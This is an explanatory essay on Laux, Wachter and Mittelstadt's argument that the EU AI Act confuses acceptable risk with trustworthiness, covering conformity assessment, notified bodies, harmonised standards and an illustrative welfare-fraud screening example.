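# Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt on trustworthiness and acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

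## The article and the law it examined

The European Union (EU) set out to foster "trustworthy" artificial intelligence (AI) with its AI Act. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Act treats an AI system as trustworthy once experts have judged its risks acceptable, but that trustworthiness and acceptable risk are different things. On their account, both a system and the institution that uses it must earn trust and keep earning it, so no assessment made before the system goes on sale can settle whether it deserves trust.

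Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote the article at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford. A preprint, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022), appeared on SSRN, an online repository for social-science papers. The journal *Regulation & Governance* published the finished article online on 6 February 2023 and then in volume 18, issue 1, pages 3 to 32, so it may also be cited as Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024).

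The article came out before the EU passed the Act. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt examined the draft that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published in April 2021 (hereafter "the 2021 proposal"). The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the member states, still had to agree on a common text and were discussing the draft. The enacted Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, keeps the draft's basic design.

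### How the Act works

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission illustrates with examples. The Act bans uses that pose an "unacceptable" risk, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character. High-risk systems, the next level, may enter the market only if they meet set requirements; they include software that sorts job applicants' CVs. The third level carries duties of disclosure, so people who talk to a chatbot, for instance, must be able to know that it is a machine. The Act adds no rules for the lowest level, which includes spam filters and the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) already had the same four levels.

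Nearly all of the article's argument concerns the high-risk level. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of answers to common questions about the Act, describes two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. It may be a safety component of a product covered by other EU safety laws, which are listed in Annex I of the Act, or be such a product itself, as AI-based medical software can be. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas that include education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Classification depends on the purpose, so the same technique can be high-risk in one use and free of special rules in another.

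Suppose a company builds software that helps a city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. In *Risk levels*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives this kind of decision as an example of strict regulation. The company is the "provider", the party that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The city is the "deployer", the party that uses the system (the 2021 proposal said "user"). Before the sale, the company must assess and reduce the system's risks and use data good enough to keep discriminatory results to a minimum. The system must log its own activity so that someone can trace a result later. The company must also give the authorities detailed documentation and the city clear information, and build in human oversight and a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

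The city, for its part, must follow the instructions for use and put a suitably equipped person in charge of oversight. As a public authority, it must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. It must inform the claimants, who can ask for an explanation if the city decides their case with the system's help.

A conformity assessment checks whether the company has done its part. The Act requires the provider to complete this assessment before it markets the system or puts it into service, and to repeat it if it substantially changes the system. For some systems, an independent organisation called a "notified body" must carry out the assessment, for a fee. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the only Annex III systems that currently call for notified bodies are biometric ones, such as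 those that recognise faces. The company with the welfare software therefore carries out its own assessment.

The requirements are broad, and a phrase like "high level of accuracy" gives an engineer no figure to aim at. The Act leaves such detail largely to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming the system meets the requirements the standard covers. This gives the standards much weight in practice, and the European Commission calls them decisive for legal certainty. In May 2023 it asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, but they missed the August 2025 deadline.

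This follows the pattern of European product-safety law, under which a manufacturer shows that a machine or a toy meets essential requirements and may then sell it throughout the EU. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal gives the smooth working of the EU's internal market as the primary objective, while the project's concern with trust had a different origin.

### Trust as a policy goal

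"Trustworthy AI" was a term of EU policy before the Commission drafted any law. A High-Level Expert Group, which the Commission had appointed to advise it, presented guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. As the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them, AI deserves the name if it is lawful, ethical and robust, and in particular if it meets seven requirements:

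- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep the system under proper supervision;
- technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong;
- privacy and data governance, which takes in the quality of data and the question of who may have access to it;
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI, and they get explanations suited to them;
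- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is free of unfair bias and open to people with disabilities, and its makers involve the relevant stakeholders throughout its life;
- societal and environmental well-being, including that of future generations;
- accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people who suffer harm can get redress.

The guidelines were voluntary for developers. A self-assessment checklist followed in July 2020. Several of the seven requirements later became legal duties for high-risk systems, most clearly human oversight, robustness, transparency and data quality. Those duties do not include environmental well-being or stakeholder involvement.

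The European Commission made the economic case for trust in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out policy options for public comment. The Commission called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of digital technology and, in a later passage that Laux and colleagues quote, named lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". Its concern with trust reflected a worry that Europe was falling behind other regions. By the White Paper's figures, Europe invested some €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia.

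The Commission's remedy had two parts. The "ecosystem of excellence" covered research, skills and funding. The "ecosystem of trust" covered regulation, which was meant to give citizens the confidence to take up AI and give companies and public bodies the legal certainty to build with it. The Commission reasoned that rules would make AI systems trustworthy, that the public would then trust them, and that this trust would lead to wider use. The second step can fail, because a system can deserve trust and still not get it. Laux and colleagues nevertheless think that signalling trustworthiness is the most promising option for a regulator who wants people to adopt a new technology, since nobody can create trust on command.

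They also hold that the 2021 proposal took over the White Paper's "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks. The proposal's own wording is a little narrower: the European Commission's memorandum attributes the twin objective to the White Paper and states that the proposal "aims to implement the second objective", the one about risks. But the next sentence adds the aim that people should have the confidence to embrace AI, so uptake was at least an intended effect of the rules. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation of 2026 has since supported their reading by listing the promotion of the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy AI" among the aims of the enacted Act. The aim of promoting uptake matters for the criticism because a law meant to make people use AI more depends on what they come to believe about AI, whereas a pure safety law could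 succeed without changing their beliefs.

### Public institutions only

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt confine their analysis to AI in public institutions such as courts, welfare offices and health services, partly because the Commission wanted these institutions to adopt AI first. In its White Paper, the Commission called it "essential" that the public sector, especially healthcare and transport, "rapidly" begin to deploy AI, and it later spoke of making the public sector a "trailblazer". Another reason was that scholars had studied older government technology at length as "eGovernment" but had done much less research on how citizens receive AI. Findings from business apply poorly to bodies that do not seek a profit from their customers.

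The more important reasons concern power. A customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can change banks, but someone who applies for benefits or appears in court usually cannot go elsewhere, and has to pay for the service through taxes or insurance premiums whether or not it uses AI. Such coercive power needs justification, so using AI in public services raises a question of legitimacy that using it on a shopping site does not. Citizens who lose trust in an institution may also stop supporting it and complying with its decisions, which makes it less effective.

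The state has a duty to protect citizens from harm by AI, but it also wants to use AI to make its own offices more efficient. Laux and colleagues mention two public-sector systems that they say drew widespread criticism and stopped operating. In the Netherlands, authorities used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods, and in Denmark, an algorithm profiled families to detect vulnerable children early.

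The focus on public institutions suits the argument, since trust matters most where people cannot opt out, but it also limits how widely the argument applies. The Act classifies both a private recruiter's CV filter and a city's welfare software as high-risk and sets much the same requirements for their providers, but a conclusion about the welfare software need not hold for the CV filter.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt pose two research questions, both based on the difference between trust and trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party under risk and uncertainty. Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. They call trust "well-placed" when its degree matches the degree of trustworthiness. The first question is under what circumstances the AI Act could lead citizens to have well-placed trust in AI. The second is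 whether trustworthiness requires anything that the EU's approach has left out. They address both questions through a review of earlier research on trust in public-sector AI.

### The law since the article

Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. According to the Council of the EU's overview, *Artificial intelligence act*, the Council adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its parts take effect in stages. The first bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many other systems run, have applied since 2 August 2025. The article does not cover those models.

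The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. In the preamble, the EU justifies the delay by the late arrival of the standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which threatened to make compliance much more expensive. As of December 2026, the company with the welfare software does not yet have to carry out a conformity assessment, and nobody can yet observe whether such assessments raise citizens' trust. Any test of the article's predictions has to rely on the text of the law, draft standards and research into trust elsewhere.

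Besides moving dates, the Omnibus banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect in December 2026. The Omnibus also softened the duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a single template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. Instead, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes an optional template.

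## Why acceptable risk is not the same as trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues argue that the EU confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Whether they are right depends on what those terms mean and how the law uses them.

### Four terms

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and it usually concerns something specific. A woman who claims benefits may trust the welfare office to keep her file private but not to pay her the right amount.

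Trustworthiness is a fact about the party being trusted. The philosopher Onora O'Neill looks for it in evidence of honesty, competence and reliability, as Ho and Caals (2024) report in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, an analysis of the Act focused on health care. The claimant's belief that the office is trustworthy is a fact about her, not about the office. Well-placed trust has to match how trustworthy the office is, so she can go wrong by trusting it too much or too little.

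To call a risk acceptable is to judge that somebody may run it, or impose it on others, because it stays below some threshold. The enacted Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Engineers can try to estimate both, but they can't determine by measurement whether one wrongful refusal of benefits in 200 is acceptable. As Laux and colleagues stress, whoever sets the threshold therefore makes a value judgement.

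### Cases in which they come apart

Suppose the city that bought the welfare software assigns an official to review its decisions and announces that a person checks every one. The official approves whatever the software proposes. If claimants find the announcement reassuring, they will trust the system more even though its decisions haven't changed. Laux and colleagues use a case like this to argue that trust in AI could be "gameable". Experiments are needed to show how people actually respond to such assurances, but the possibility that trust can rise in this way is enough to distinguish it from trustworthiness.

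People can also reasonably distrust an institution that is trustworthy. The philosopher Naomi Scheman writes of "rational distrust of the apparently trustworthy", in which groups that have faced discrimination may distrust people whose credentials satisfy everyone else. Suppose the welfare office has reformed itself, but a claimant from such a group still distrusts it. She has good reasons, given what she knows, but her distrust is not well-placed because the office is now trustworthy. Reasonable trust is therefore also different from well-placed trust, and a regulator who wants only well-placed trust will treat her distrust as a mistake.

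In a third case, from O'Neill, the UK tried to demonstrate trustworthiness by requiring annual reports to Parliament on the detailed use of animals in scientific laboratories. This seemingly only increased public mistrust of scientists and the pharmaceutical industry. But this is only one episode, and perhaps people learned something from the reports that they had good reason to dislike, in which case the fall in trust was not a failure. Laux and colleagues conclude only that transparency can be a proper requirement of trustworthiness and still fail to produce trust, and that it would be a fallacy to infer that secrecy produces trust instead.

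These cases all separate trust from trustworthiness, but the charge against the EU depends on a gap between trustworthiness and acceptable risk. Ho and Caals, who reject the charge, give a good example of such a gap. A hospital may have comprehensive, up-to-date procedures that would lead a careful visitor to call it reliable. She may still not trust it, because she doubts that the staff care about patients or will apply the procedures faithfully. Similarly, every expert may find the error rate of the welfare office's software tolerable while the office loses appeals and leaves letters unanswered. Conversely, a surgeon who frankly tells a patient that most people would refuse an operation is trustworthy, even though the operation's risk may be unacceptable.

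### The wording of the law

The European Commission never wrote in its 2021 proposal that a trustworthy system is one with acceptable risks. That interpretation depends on reading several passages together, some of which are in the recitals (the numbered paragraphs of the preamble that explain a law's purposes).

- The explanatory memorandum calls the rules for high-risk systems "mandatory requirements for trustworthy AI".
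- Under Recital 27, those requirements should ensure that the systems "do not pose unacceptable risks to important Union public interests".
- Recital 62 calls for a conformity assessment before marketing, in order to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".
- Article 9(4), as Laux and colleagues quote it, demands that any residual risk, the risk left over after all protective measures, be "acceptable".

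We can fairly infer that a system receives the label by passing an assessment of whether it meets requirements meant to keep out unacceptable risks.

Laux and colleagues also count the list of banned practices as evidence, since the Commission considered these "unacceptable as contravening Union values". But "unacceptable" has a different meaning there. When lawmakers ban social scoring by public authorities, they rule out the whole practice, so no expert has to estimate a residual risk and compare it with a threshold. Only the passages about high-risk systems fit the rest of the argument.

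Laux and colleagues write that acceptable risk was central to the 2019 ethics guidelines, though it was absent from the 2020 White Paper. The expert group behind the guidelines wanted developers to prevent "unacceptable harm". In its checklist, they had to consider whether a failure of their system could lead to "societally unacceptable results" such as discrimination, and whether they could tell when it made an "unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". Where principles conflict and no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, for instance because human dignity is at stake, the group said the project should not proceed in that form. Laux and colleagues conclude that acceptability was the threshold for ethical AI as well. This is the weaker part of their evidence, because "unacceptable" is an everyday term of disapproval. Telling developers to avoid unacceptable discrimination does not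 define trustworthiness, especially since the group lists seven requirements for it, including accountability.

Most of this language survives in the enacted Act. Under Article 1(1), part of the Act's purpose is to promote "human centric and trustworthy" AI. The rule on residual risk is now Article 9(5), which requires that the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The sentence about unacceptable risks moved from Recital 27 to Recital 46. The new Recital 27 sets out the expert group's seven principles, so the preamble now describes trustworthiness more fully than the proposal did. Ho and Caals count more than 20 uses of "trustworthy" and related words in the Act, which does not define them.

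### The argument

Set out in steps, the case against the Act runs as follows:

1. The Act seeks to increase the use of AI by making AI trustworthy.
2. It treats a system as trustworthy when the system's risks are acceptable.
3. Acceptability is a judgement that experts make against a threshold before the system goes on sale.
4. Trustworthiness grows or decays over time, belongs to institutions as well as to systems, and is the measure of whether people's trust is justified.

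If all four hold, acceptability cannot replace trustworthiness. Judging a system's risk acceptable would not settle whether the public should trust the system or the office that runs it, and calling the system "trustworthy" would confuse the trust people have with the trust they ought to have.

The claim about uptake is well supported. In the memorandum, the European Commission predicted that the market for AI would flourish partly through "higher demand due to higher trust", and that the rules would "promote public trust in the use of AI" by national administrations. In the text that the Council of the EU adopted, Recital 2 refers to making the Union a leader in the uptake of trustworthy AI, and Recital 6 refers to "the need to build trust".

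The same prediction also relied on legal certainty, which would bring more AI products to market, and on removing obstacles to cross-border trade. Both can increase the use of AI even if no citizen's opinion changes. This matters particularly in the public sector, where the office decides whether to adopt the software and the claimant is bound by that decision. Distrust there would lead less to low uptake than to the loss of support and compliance that Laux and colleagues fear.

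### Does the Act equate the two?

Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022) read the proposal in the same way as Laux and colleagues. In *Legal Provocations for HCI*, a paper for researchers who study how people interact with computers, they concluded that trustworthiness for EU governance is "fundamentally about risk management". They did not mean this as a complaint, because ethical accounts of trustworthiness had let companies endorse high principles and change little, whereas the proposal would give the word a legal meaning that no provider could ignore.

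The structure of the Act counts against this. Acceptable residual risk is one requirement in Article 9, and the neighbouring articles add the others for high-risk systems, from data quality to cybersecurity. A company fails its assessment if its software keeps no logs, even if that software carries little risk. So the second step is false if "treats as" means "defines as".

A weaker version of the claim still holds. In Recital 43 of the proposal, the European Commission justified the requirements as a whole as "necessary to effectively mitigate the risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. On that reasoning, logs and documentation matter because they reduce risk. Article 9(3) of the enacted Act limits the risks to be managed to those that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. This largely excludes risks that come from a careless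 welfare office. The Act therefore certifies a system as trustworthy if it meets requirements chosen for their effect on risk. That standard is broader than "acceptable residual risk" but much narrower than deserving trust.

Replying to the article, Ho and Caals argue that the Act uses acceptability of risk to align AI systems and regulation, rather than conflating it with trustworthiness. They borrow the idea of "proxies of trustworthiness" from work on health research, where volunteers cannot inspect a study themselves and rely on signs such as consent procedures, anonymised data and public engagement. Under the AI Act, the class of risk determines which signs a provider must produce. High-risk systems need the most, including the CE marking, a European mark of conformity that buyers can rely on because they cannot test everything themselves. On this view, trustworthiness is a property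 of the entire arrangement, which also includes the regulators who oversee the marking, a European AI Office, a board of member states, a panel of scientists and an advisory forum.

They also point out that the Act covers situations where the usual signs are inadequate. In a "regulatory sandbox", a provider tests a new system under an authority's supervision, following a plan they have both agreed. A provider that follows the plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for damage to third parties. Providers can also test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, again under a plan and with safeguards. Ho and Caals call this kind of trust "participatory" because the parties have to negotiate over time what will count as evidence. Such negotiations would serve little purpose if the law simply equated trustworthiness with a threshold of risk.

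This reply defeats the charge that the Act simply equates acceptable risk with trustworthiness. It is less effective against the weaker version of the charge, because a proxy is different from what it stands for, and one can always ask how good a proxy it is. Ho and Caals describe risk as the basis on which the regime devises and assigns the proxies, and they explicitly set aside the complex relationship between trust and risk. They also cite O'Neill's warning that mechanisms for checking an institution's performance can reward dishonesty. They further suggest that the EU is building an environment for trust "rather than to engineer trust", but this is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that forecast higher demand as a result of higher trust.

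### A single judgement or a continuing one

Laux and colleagues object that the Act sharply divides systems into trustworthy and untrustworthy before they reach the market, although trustworthiness requires repeated controls, communication and accountability. Article 9 offers a strong defence against this objection. It describes risk management as "a continuous iterative process" that runs through the entire life of the system, and it requires the provider to evaluate new risks using data gathered after the sale. The 2021 proposal already required providers to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents.

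Ferrario's *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains how conformity assessment and monitoring fit together. The assessment fixes the system's intended purpose and the requirements it has to meet, and monitoring tracks whether it continues to meet them. A change is a "substantial modification" if it alters the intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider had not planned for it in the original assessment. The modified system is then treated as new and needs a new assessment. Ferrario mentions Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt's article only in passing, as a discussion of a "supposed conflation", but this analysis counts against the view that the assessment is a one-off verdict.

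An example from Ferrario also shows what the continuing checks leave out. Software sorts patients in an emergency department into high and low priority. When a respiratory disease breaks out and mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the software overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. The hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy holds steady, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree, and some stop trusting it. Whether it is legally the same system depends on what the provider had planned for and whether the changes affect compliance or purpose. Neither the clinicians' loss of trust nor how well the hospital handled the episode affects the answer.

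The objection is therefore right about timing. Providers have to revisit their judgement of whether a risk is acceptable under the Act, and the article's third step needs rewording to reflect this. But the later checks apply the same requirements as the original one, and the outcome is still a yes or a no. Although Recitals 64 and 123 of the enacted Act refer to a "high level" of trustworthiness, Ferrario notes that the Act gives no way to work out such a level from its components. A mark that is either present or absent gives little help to a claimant who wants to trust the system as much as it deserves.

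### Can anyone trust a machine?

The fourth step assumes that an AI system can be trustworthy. Some philosophers deny this. They argue that trust involves an attitude to the other party's intentions or goodwill, and that a betrayed person has a complaint that the owner of a broken machine lacks. On their view, software has functions but no intentions, so people can rely on it as they rely on a bridge, and be disappointed when it fails, but they cannot trust it. Laux and colleagues acknowledge this position but set it aside because policymakers speak of trust in AI and the article examines their policy.

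Other accounts of trust do not require the trusted party to have a mind. Ho and Caals draw on a model by Ferrario and others with three layers. In "simple" trust, someone relies on a thing to do a job without seeking more information about it. In "reflective" trust, she has some confidence in it, for example from past experience, and in "paradigmatic" trust she has sound reasons. Ferrario's paper on the Act instead adapts an idea of the philosopher Katherine Hawley, for whom trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. On this account, an AI system deserves trust if it upholds a documented set of commitments, for instance on accuracy, robustness and fairness. But it is more natural to see these as the provider's commitments, since the provider writes the documentation and has to answer for it. Ho and Caals also cite Hawley,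 for the view that reliability is what people really expect of non-human entities.

If the sceptics are right, part of the article's argument fails. Reliability is then the most we can ask of the welfare software itself, and a judgement of acceptable risk comes close to establishing reliability within agreed limits. The Act would be applying roughly the right test to the software, and its only error would be to call software that passes "trustworthy". But the sceptics' objection doesn't apply to the provider or the welfare office. Both consist of people who can make and break promises, and the article's argument is mainly about institutions anyway, since it is restricted to public ones. The fourth step therefore holds for institutions even if the sceptics are right about machines.

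The enacted Act deals with institutions better than the draft that Laux and colleagues read. Under Recital 58 of the proposal, users had to do little more than follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep records, and Laux and colleagues complain that people affected by a decision had no defined role at all. The enacted Act adds the city's assessment of fundamental rights, the claimant's right to an explanation and the claimant's right to complain to a supervisory authority. These rules concern the conduct of the office, and the residual risk of its software reveals very little about that conduct. Laux and colleagues would add that being able to hold an office to account does not justify trust in it unless someone actually does so.

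## Who decides which risks are acceptable

The enacted Act requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable", but that wording doesn't specify who decides. Laux and colleagues consider the choice of decision-maker crucial because setting the threshold for acceptable risk is a value judgement.

### A choice between two settings

In an invented example, a welfare office uses software to screen 100,000 claimants for fraud, and 2% of them (2,000 people) are committing it. The provider can adjust how readily the software flags people. Setting A catches 80% of the fraudulent claimants and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, while setting B catches 50% and wrongly flags 1%.

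| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants caught | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claimants missed | 400 | 1,000 |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 4,900 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about 75% | about 49% |

Moving from B to A catches 600 more fraudulent claimants and wrongly flags 3,920 more honest people. Preferring A therefore means accepting more than six wrongful flags for each additional case of fraud caught. Engineers can measure these rates, but they can't determine from technical facts whether that is too many. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because software that flagged nobody would be right about roughly 98% of claimants, the same as B and more than A, which is right about roughly 94.7%.

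Whether the risk is acceptable depends partly on what happens after a flag. A wrongful flag mostly wastes staff time if a caseworker reads the file first, but it may leave someone unable to pay the rent if the office stops payments at once. It also matters whether the 4,900 people are spread across the city or mostly belong to one ethnic group.

### Experts or the public

Laux and colleagues contrast two models of risk regulation. In the first, which they associate with the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, experts both assess the risks and decide which are acceptable, because laypeople and politicians regularly misjudge the costs and benefits of a new technology. They call this model paternalistic or technocratic. The best argument for it is that the attention a harm receives is a poor measure of how serious it is. One newspaper story about a rich fraudster could lead a city council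 to favour setting A before anyone had counted the honest people that setting would flag. An expert who has to compare both columns of the table is less likely to overlook them.

In the second model, which the philosopher Tim Lewens describes, non-experts help assess risks and decide how to regulate them. Laux and colleagues add the philosopher Martin Kusch's distinction between epistemic and political asymmetry, which means that experts may know more than laypeople without being entitled to more say. In the welfare example, once the error rates are known, the engineer has no special authority to decide how many wrongful flags are acceptable for each case of fraud caught. Claimants, who are harmed by the errors, may also know better than the engineer what a stopped payment does to a household.

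A public vote would not necessarily protect the people most at risk, because most voters don't claim benefits and might choose A. Harrison and Luna-Reyes propose that developers, experts and affected people build and test public-sector AI together, but Laux and colleagues point out that the proposal doesn't explain how to use feedback from non-experts so that the resulting trust is justified.

The two models conflict less if experts estimate a risk and somebody with a public mandate decides whether to accept it. The European Commission took this view in a 2000 paper on precaution, where it called judging the acceptable level of risk for society "an eminently political responsibility" (quoted in Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*).

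### Providers as their own assessors

The AI Act leaves most decisions about which risks are acceptable to companies. Laux and colleagues place the 2021 proposal closer to the expert model because developers would mostly judge whether their own systems' risks are acceptable, on the assumption that they have more expertise than a public authority. They see a tension between this approach and the 2019 ethics guidelines, which also included procedural requirements, such as transparency, that help outsiders hold a system to account.

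The enacted Act keeps this approach. Article 43 prescribes self-assessment ("internal control") for every use in Annex III except biometrics. The welfare company may pay an outside auditor, but the Act does not require one.

This is a poor version of the expert model, because the case for experts assumes that they have no stake in the answer, and the welfare company has one. Further testing costs it money and delays the sale, and a buyer who wants to save on benefits may be more impressed by 1,600 cases of fraud than by 1,000. Laux and colleagues cite earlier criticism by Nathalie Smuha and others that the proposal outsourced decisions about acceptable risk to providers with an economic interest in selling. In the Act's defence, the provider knows the system best, and authorities can inspect its documentation and fine it for breaches. But an inspector who finds a well-documented choice of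 setting A still needs a standard for judging that choice.

### The independence of notified bodies

Citizens who cannot check the evidence themselves have to rely on someone who can, so Laux and colleagues want impartial intermediaries. They also suggest that laypeople can reasonably judge developers by how willing they are to submit to outside review. Outside review is especially important in the public sector, where the state has to follow rules it makes itself.

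Notified bodies could fill this role, but Laux and colleagues worry that the industry might "capture" them, so that they serve the companies they assess. Under the 2021 proposal, providers could choose which notified body to hire and paid it a fee, so a strict assessor might lose the next commission to a more lenient one. The danger grows if a few large developers come to dominate the market, since each would then account for much of an assessor's income. The proposal did require notified bodies to be independent and impartial, but Laux and colleagues doubt that a legal requirement is enough when assessors have a financial reason to be lenient. They offer no evidence that notified bodies for AI have behaved this way. They argue from incentives, which they had examined earlier for audits of online platforms.

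Article 31 of the enacted Act keeps the duty of independence and also bars notified bodies from consultancy work that might conflict with it. The financial incentive remains, because Article 43 still lets the provider choose any notified body. The exception is biometric systems meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, where a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

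For most public services, however, the risk of capture hardly arises, because no notified body is involved. Even a provider of biometric software can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, so notified bodies could have a still smaller role once those standards exist. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other uses in Annex III. Until it does, the welfare company's self-assessment is a bigger problem than the independence of notified bodies, because the company doesn't have to hire one.

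### What the enacted Act gives claimants

The protections that the enacted Act added for people affected by a system's decisions are in Articles 27, 85 and 86.

Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. The welfare office must describe how it will use the software, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what the office will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the supervisory authority. The assessment is the best opportunity to ask whether 4,900 wrongful flags are too many. But the article sets no limit on the harm and doesn't oblige the office to consult claimants. The preamble only suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups.

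Under Article 86, a claimant who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the software's output can demand a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the supervisory authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the claimant to a ruling on her own case.

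These rights mainly help people challenge a decision after it has been made. A wrongly flagged claimant can learn that the software flagged her, but these articles give her no right to help choose the setting that made the mistake likely. If the company chose that setting in line with the Act, her complaint may fail.

### Three pathways for standards

The provider's discretion also depends on technical standards, which the article barely discusses. Laux and colleagues remark near the end that the Act looks incomplete without further sectoral rules or standardisation, and that additional norms would face the same problems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had already given standards more weight in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), where they wrote that standardisation was arguably "where the real rule-making" would occur. One reason is the presumption of conformity.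 *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that this presumption lets a provider rely on a shared method instead of defending its own approach in detail.

In a companion paper, *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) ask how standards bodies should deal with "hard normative questions". Answering such a question means committing to one interpretation of a contested value, such as fairness, or fixing an acceptable trade-off between competing interests. The choice between settings A and B is one such question.

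On the first pathway, standards bodies themselves decide which risks are acceptable. They could write a maximum rate of wrongful flags into a standard. Laux and colleagues object that these bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to do so, since industry has great influence in them and the public hardly takes part. They also doubt that the bodies would succeed. The 52 members of the expert group behind the 2019 guidelines worked for nine months without agreeing on "red lines" for AI. Standards also usually apply to many uses at once, and an error rate that is fair for benefits may be wrong for medical triage.

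The second pathway is to look for existing agreement, for example in national or international law, and write it into the standard. Laux and colleagues expect European bodies to choose this pathway, mainly because of the record of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). When ISO developed ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, one of its committees wanted a document that organisations could be certified against. An advisory group with members from business, labour, civil society and the United Nations recommended guidance only, arguing that ISO had no authority to set social obligations, and ISO agreed. The drafters still quarrelled over the precautionary principle, and some governments feared that their experts' positions might influence international law.

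ISO has shown the same reluctance in its later work on AI. Its 2021 report on bias describes ways to measure unfairness but does not define fairness. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that does allow certification, leaves organisations to decide what counts as good enough data. A certificate then shows that a company has a procedure for deciding, but the public may mistake it for proof that the company has decided well. Laux and colleagues call this a "false sense of safety". They also fear that developers and frontline staff will have to answer the questions the standards leave open, and that staff will take the blame when a system fails.

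Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt recommend a third pathway, "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would set no ethical thresholds, but would require every provider to run a minimum set of tests, document the results and make them available. The evidence might include tests for bias, several measures of fairness, explanations of the model, descriptions of the data and impact assessments. Those entitled to request it would include the organisation using the system, the people it affects, civil society groups, courts and regulators. Local decision-makers would then set the threshold. The idea comes partly from the authors' earlier work on discrimination law, in which they proposed standard statistical evidence for courts but left judges to decide how to rule.

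In the welfare example, the company would have to publish the error rates for both settings, broken down by group. The office and those who oversee it, rather than the company, would then choose the setting. This would be an improvement, because a council or court can't object to 4,900 wrongful flags if it doesn't know about them.

But the proposal has a weakness similar to the one Laux and colleagues criticize in the second pathway, because it also leaves hard questions to local people. They would have better evidence, but they might lack the time or skill to use it. The welfare office also has an interest in saving money, so giving it the decision instead of the company doesn't make the decision impartial. And two cities could choose different settings, which would expose equally honest claimants to different risks of suspicion. Disclosure needs to come with a public procedure for the final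 decision, which Laux and colleagues discuss much less than the evidence.

### The draft standard on risk management

These predictions can now be tested against CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18228 that appeared in May 2026. The draft requires each provider to set "objective criteria" for deciding which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Act does not state who judges whether a risk is acceptable. The draft's introduction gives that role to the provider, which "makes evaluations of the acceptability of the residual risks", taking the state of the art into account.

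A rule that the software may flag at most 5% of honest claimants is objective in the sense that a test can show whether the software meets it, and so is a rule that allows only 1%. Requiring objective criteria forces the company to commit to a figure and makes a bad result harder to excuse afterwards, but it doesn't settle which figure the company should choose.

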